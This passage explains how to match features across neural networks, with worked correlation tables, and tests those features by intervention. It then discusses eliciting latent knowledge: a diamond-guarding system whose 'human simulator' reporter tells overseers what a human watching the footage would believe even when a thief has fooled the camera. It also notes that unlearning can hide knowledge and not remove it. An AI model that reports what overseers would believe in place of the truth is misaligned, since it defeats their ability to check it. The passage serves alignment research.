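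*Towards Universality* (2024) applies this method to Pythia and Mamba, language models with different architectures, using a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, it takes the Mamba feature most correlated with it. Several Pythia features can then have the same counterpart, and matching from Mamba to Pythia can give different pairs.

Another method is to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation, which mathematicians call an assignment problem. Suppose the old network has features for diamonds, jewellery and glass, and the new one has three features without names:

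| Old feature | N1 | N2 | N3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Jewellery | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Glass | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

There are six possible matchings. If a program starts with the highest correlation, it matches diamond with N1, glass with N3 and jewellery with N2, for a total of 0.90 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 1.60. The matching with the highest total pairs diamond with N2, jewellery with N1 and glass with N3, which gives 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.40 = 2.05. For thousands of features, the Hungarian algorithm finds the matching with the highest total without trying all of them.

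The filter that worked best for Similarity Flooding would match diamond with N1, because each is the other's top candidate. The table does not show which method is right. N1 could be the new network's feature for diamonds, or its feature for jewellery if most of the jewellery in the texts contains diamonds. Both methods match glass with N3 despite the low correlation, so a program also needs a minimum correlation for accepting a match.

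One-to-one matching also fails when one dictionary splits a feature that the other keeps whole. Suppose the first dictionary has a feature for diamonds, and the second has separate features for natural and synthetic diamonds, which are never active together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) analyses an idealised case of this kind with a measure similar to correlation. If the two narrower features account for 64% and 36% of the diamond feature's energy (its average squared activation), their similarities to it are √0.64 = 0.8 and √0.36 = 0.6. A one-to-one matching would keep only one of them, so a goal about diamonds could lose all the synthetic ones. The paper instead divides the diamond feature between the two in proportion to their energy.

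Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, train a single dictionary for four language models with about a billion parameters each, so there are no separate dictionaries to match. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same features. The median correlation of a feature's activations across models was 0.79. Ognev and colleagues report that correlations were 1.8 times as high as when they trained separate SAEs and matched them afterwards. Part of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards the use of the same features across models.

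The researchers could also freeze the dictionary and attach a new model by training only an encoder and decoder for it. When they left out one of the four models and attached it later, the dictionary reconstructed its activations about 98% as well as an SAE trained on that model alone. An agent might keep its list of terms this way when it changes networks.

However, only 17% of the shared features had a clear enough description in at least one model. Those descriptions scored 0.85 for clarity on average across all four models. The researchers also searched for 13 kinds of concept. Most candidates failed their tests, but they report six features that passed in all four models. Other researchers join layers of different networks or translate whole embedding spaces, but neither method by itself produces a list of matching terms.

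All these methods depend on the texts the networks read. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two features always occur together in the data, a method that learns to reconstruct activations cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every diamond in the data is in the jeweller's safe, "diamond" and "contents of the safe" may end up as one feature.

### Interventions instead of axioms

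A neural network's features have no axioms, so a program like LogMap has no contradictions to find. Features for diamond and glass can both be active on the same sentence, for instance because it mentions both.

Researchers can instead remove a feature and measure how the network's output changes. Suvorikova and colleagues define the effect of a feature on an input x as

e(x) = F(a(x) − h(x)d) − F(a(x))

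Here a(x) is the layer's activations, h(x) is the strength of the feature, d is its direction, and F is the rest of the network, which turns the activations into an output.

Such a test can partly replace an axiom like "diamonds scratch glass". Suppose a text describes someone dragging a diamond across a window. If N1 represents diamonds, removing it should make the network less likely to predict a scratch. If N1 represents jewellery, removing it should also change what the network predicts about plain gold rings. The results could help a researcher choose between N1 and N2.

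Features with similar activations can have different effects. If the rest of the network is linear, the similarity of two features' effects is the similarity of their activations times the cosine similarity of the output changes their directions produce. For example, if the activations have a similarity of 0.9 and the output changes have a similarity of 0.2, the effects have a similarity of 0.18.

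Ognev and colleagues found a similar gap between models. A feature with a clear description in one model usually had a clear description in the others, with a correlation of about 0.93, but scores that depend on how a model uses the feature had a correlation of only 0.37. Still, changing a shared feature often pushed all four models towards the same concept.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that changing individual neurons steers a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, seem to hide that knowledge instead. A change in output therefore does not prove that the information is gone.

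Unlike an axiom, which applies to every case, an intervention tests only the inputs that researchers choose, and it can mislead them. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. One safeguard is to repeat the test on a random network and check that it fails there.

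### The missing reference alignment

Nobody understands the features of a large network well enough to write a reference alignment for them.

People can still check some individual cases. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, studied how to use such cases under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor uses camera footage and a plan of action to predict what the camera will show later. A second program, the reporter, reads the predictor's activations and answers "Is the diamond in the vault?" Developers train the reporter on cases where people know the answer.

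The worry is that two very different reporters would pass this training: a direct translator, which reports whether the predictor's activations represent the diamond as present, and a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the footage would believe.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
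| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | No | No | Yes |

If people can check only cases like the first two, both reporters have perfect precision and recall, and more cases of the same kind would not distinguish them. If the photograph also fooled the people labelling the training data, training would favour the human simulator. A preference for simpler programs might not help either, because translating from a very large and complex predictor could require a more complicated program than imitating a person.

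### Can a translator know where to stop?

Suppose that someone found a reliable way to train the direct translator. One argument holds that such a method, which it calls an automated ontology identifier, would have to be surprisingly powerful. It assumes two guarantees:

- The reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
- The reporter answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set, which is the set of cases that people can check.

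The first guarantee means that the new "yes" is correct, so the developers can add that case to the easy set and train another predictor and reporter. Each round adds at least one case. Combining the reporters cannot produce a wrong "yes", because none of them ever gives one. If the developers can always find a suitable predictor, the process can stop only when it answers every case correctly.

But some of those cases seem to depend on what people value. Suppose surgery turned a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. All its organs would work, but it could not digest any food on Earth and would starve. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. To decide that mirroring matters for "healthy dog" but not for "diamond in the vault", the reporter would seem to need information about human values. The training data contained only answers to factual questions, so it is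 unclear where this information would come from. The argument's proponents treat this as a reason to doubt that such identifiers exist, but they have no formal proof, nor have they shown that the process would reach every case.

One reply is that the reporter could output "ambiguous" when the old concept does not fit, and the agent could choose plans for which the output is clearly "yes". The diamond system could then make only ordinary diamonds and avoid carbon-14. This would work well for a goal that the agent can achieve without relying on ambiguous cases.

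Another objection is to the assumption that developers can always find a suitable predictor, which becomes stronger as the argument covers more cases. If these include cases where the question has no clear meaning, there was little reason to accept the assumption, so the strange conclusion is unsurprising. The process might instead stop at a smaller set of cases that follow safely from the training examples.

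Proponents answer that recognising where to stop also requires knowledge of human values. Moving or rotating a dog is harmless, and mirroring it is another simple geometric operation. A person who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would find every organ in the mirrored dog normal and label the dog healthy.
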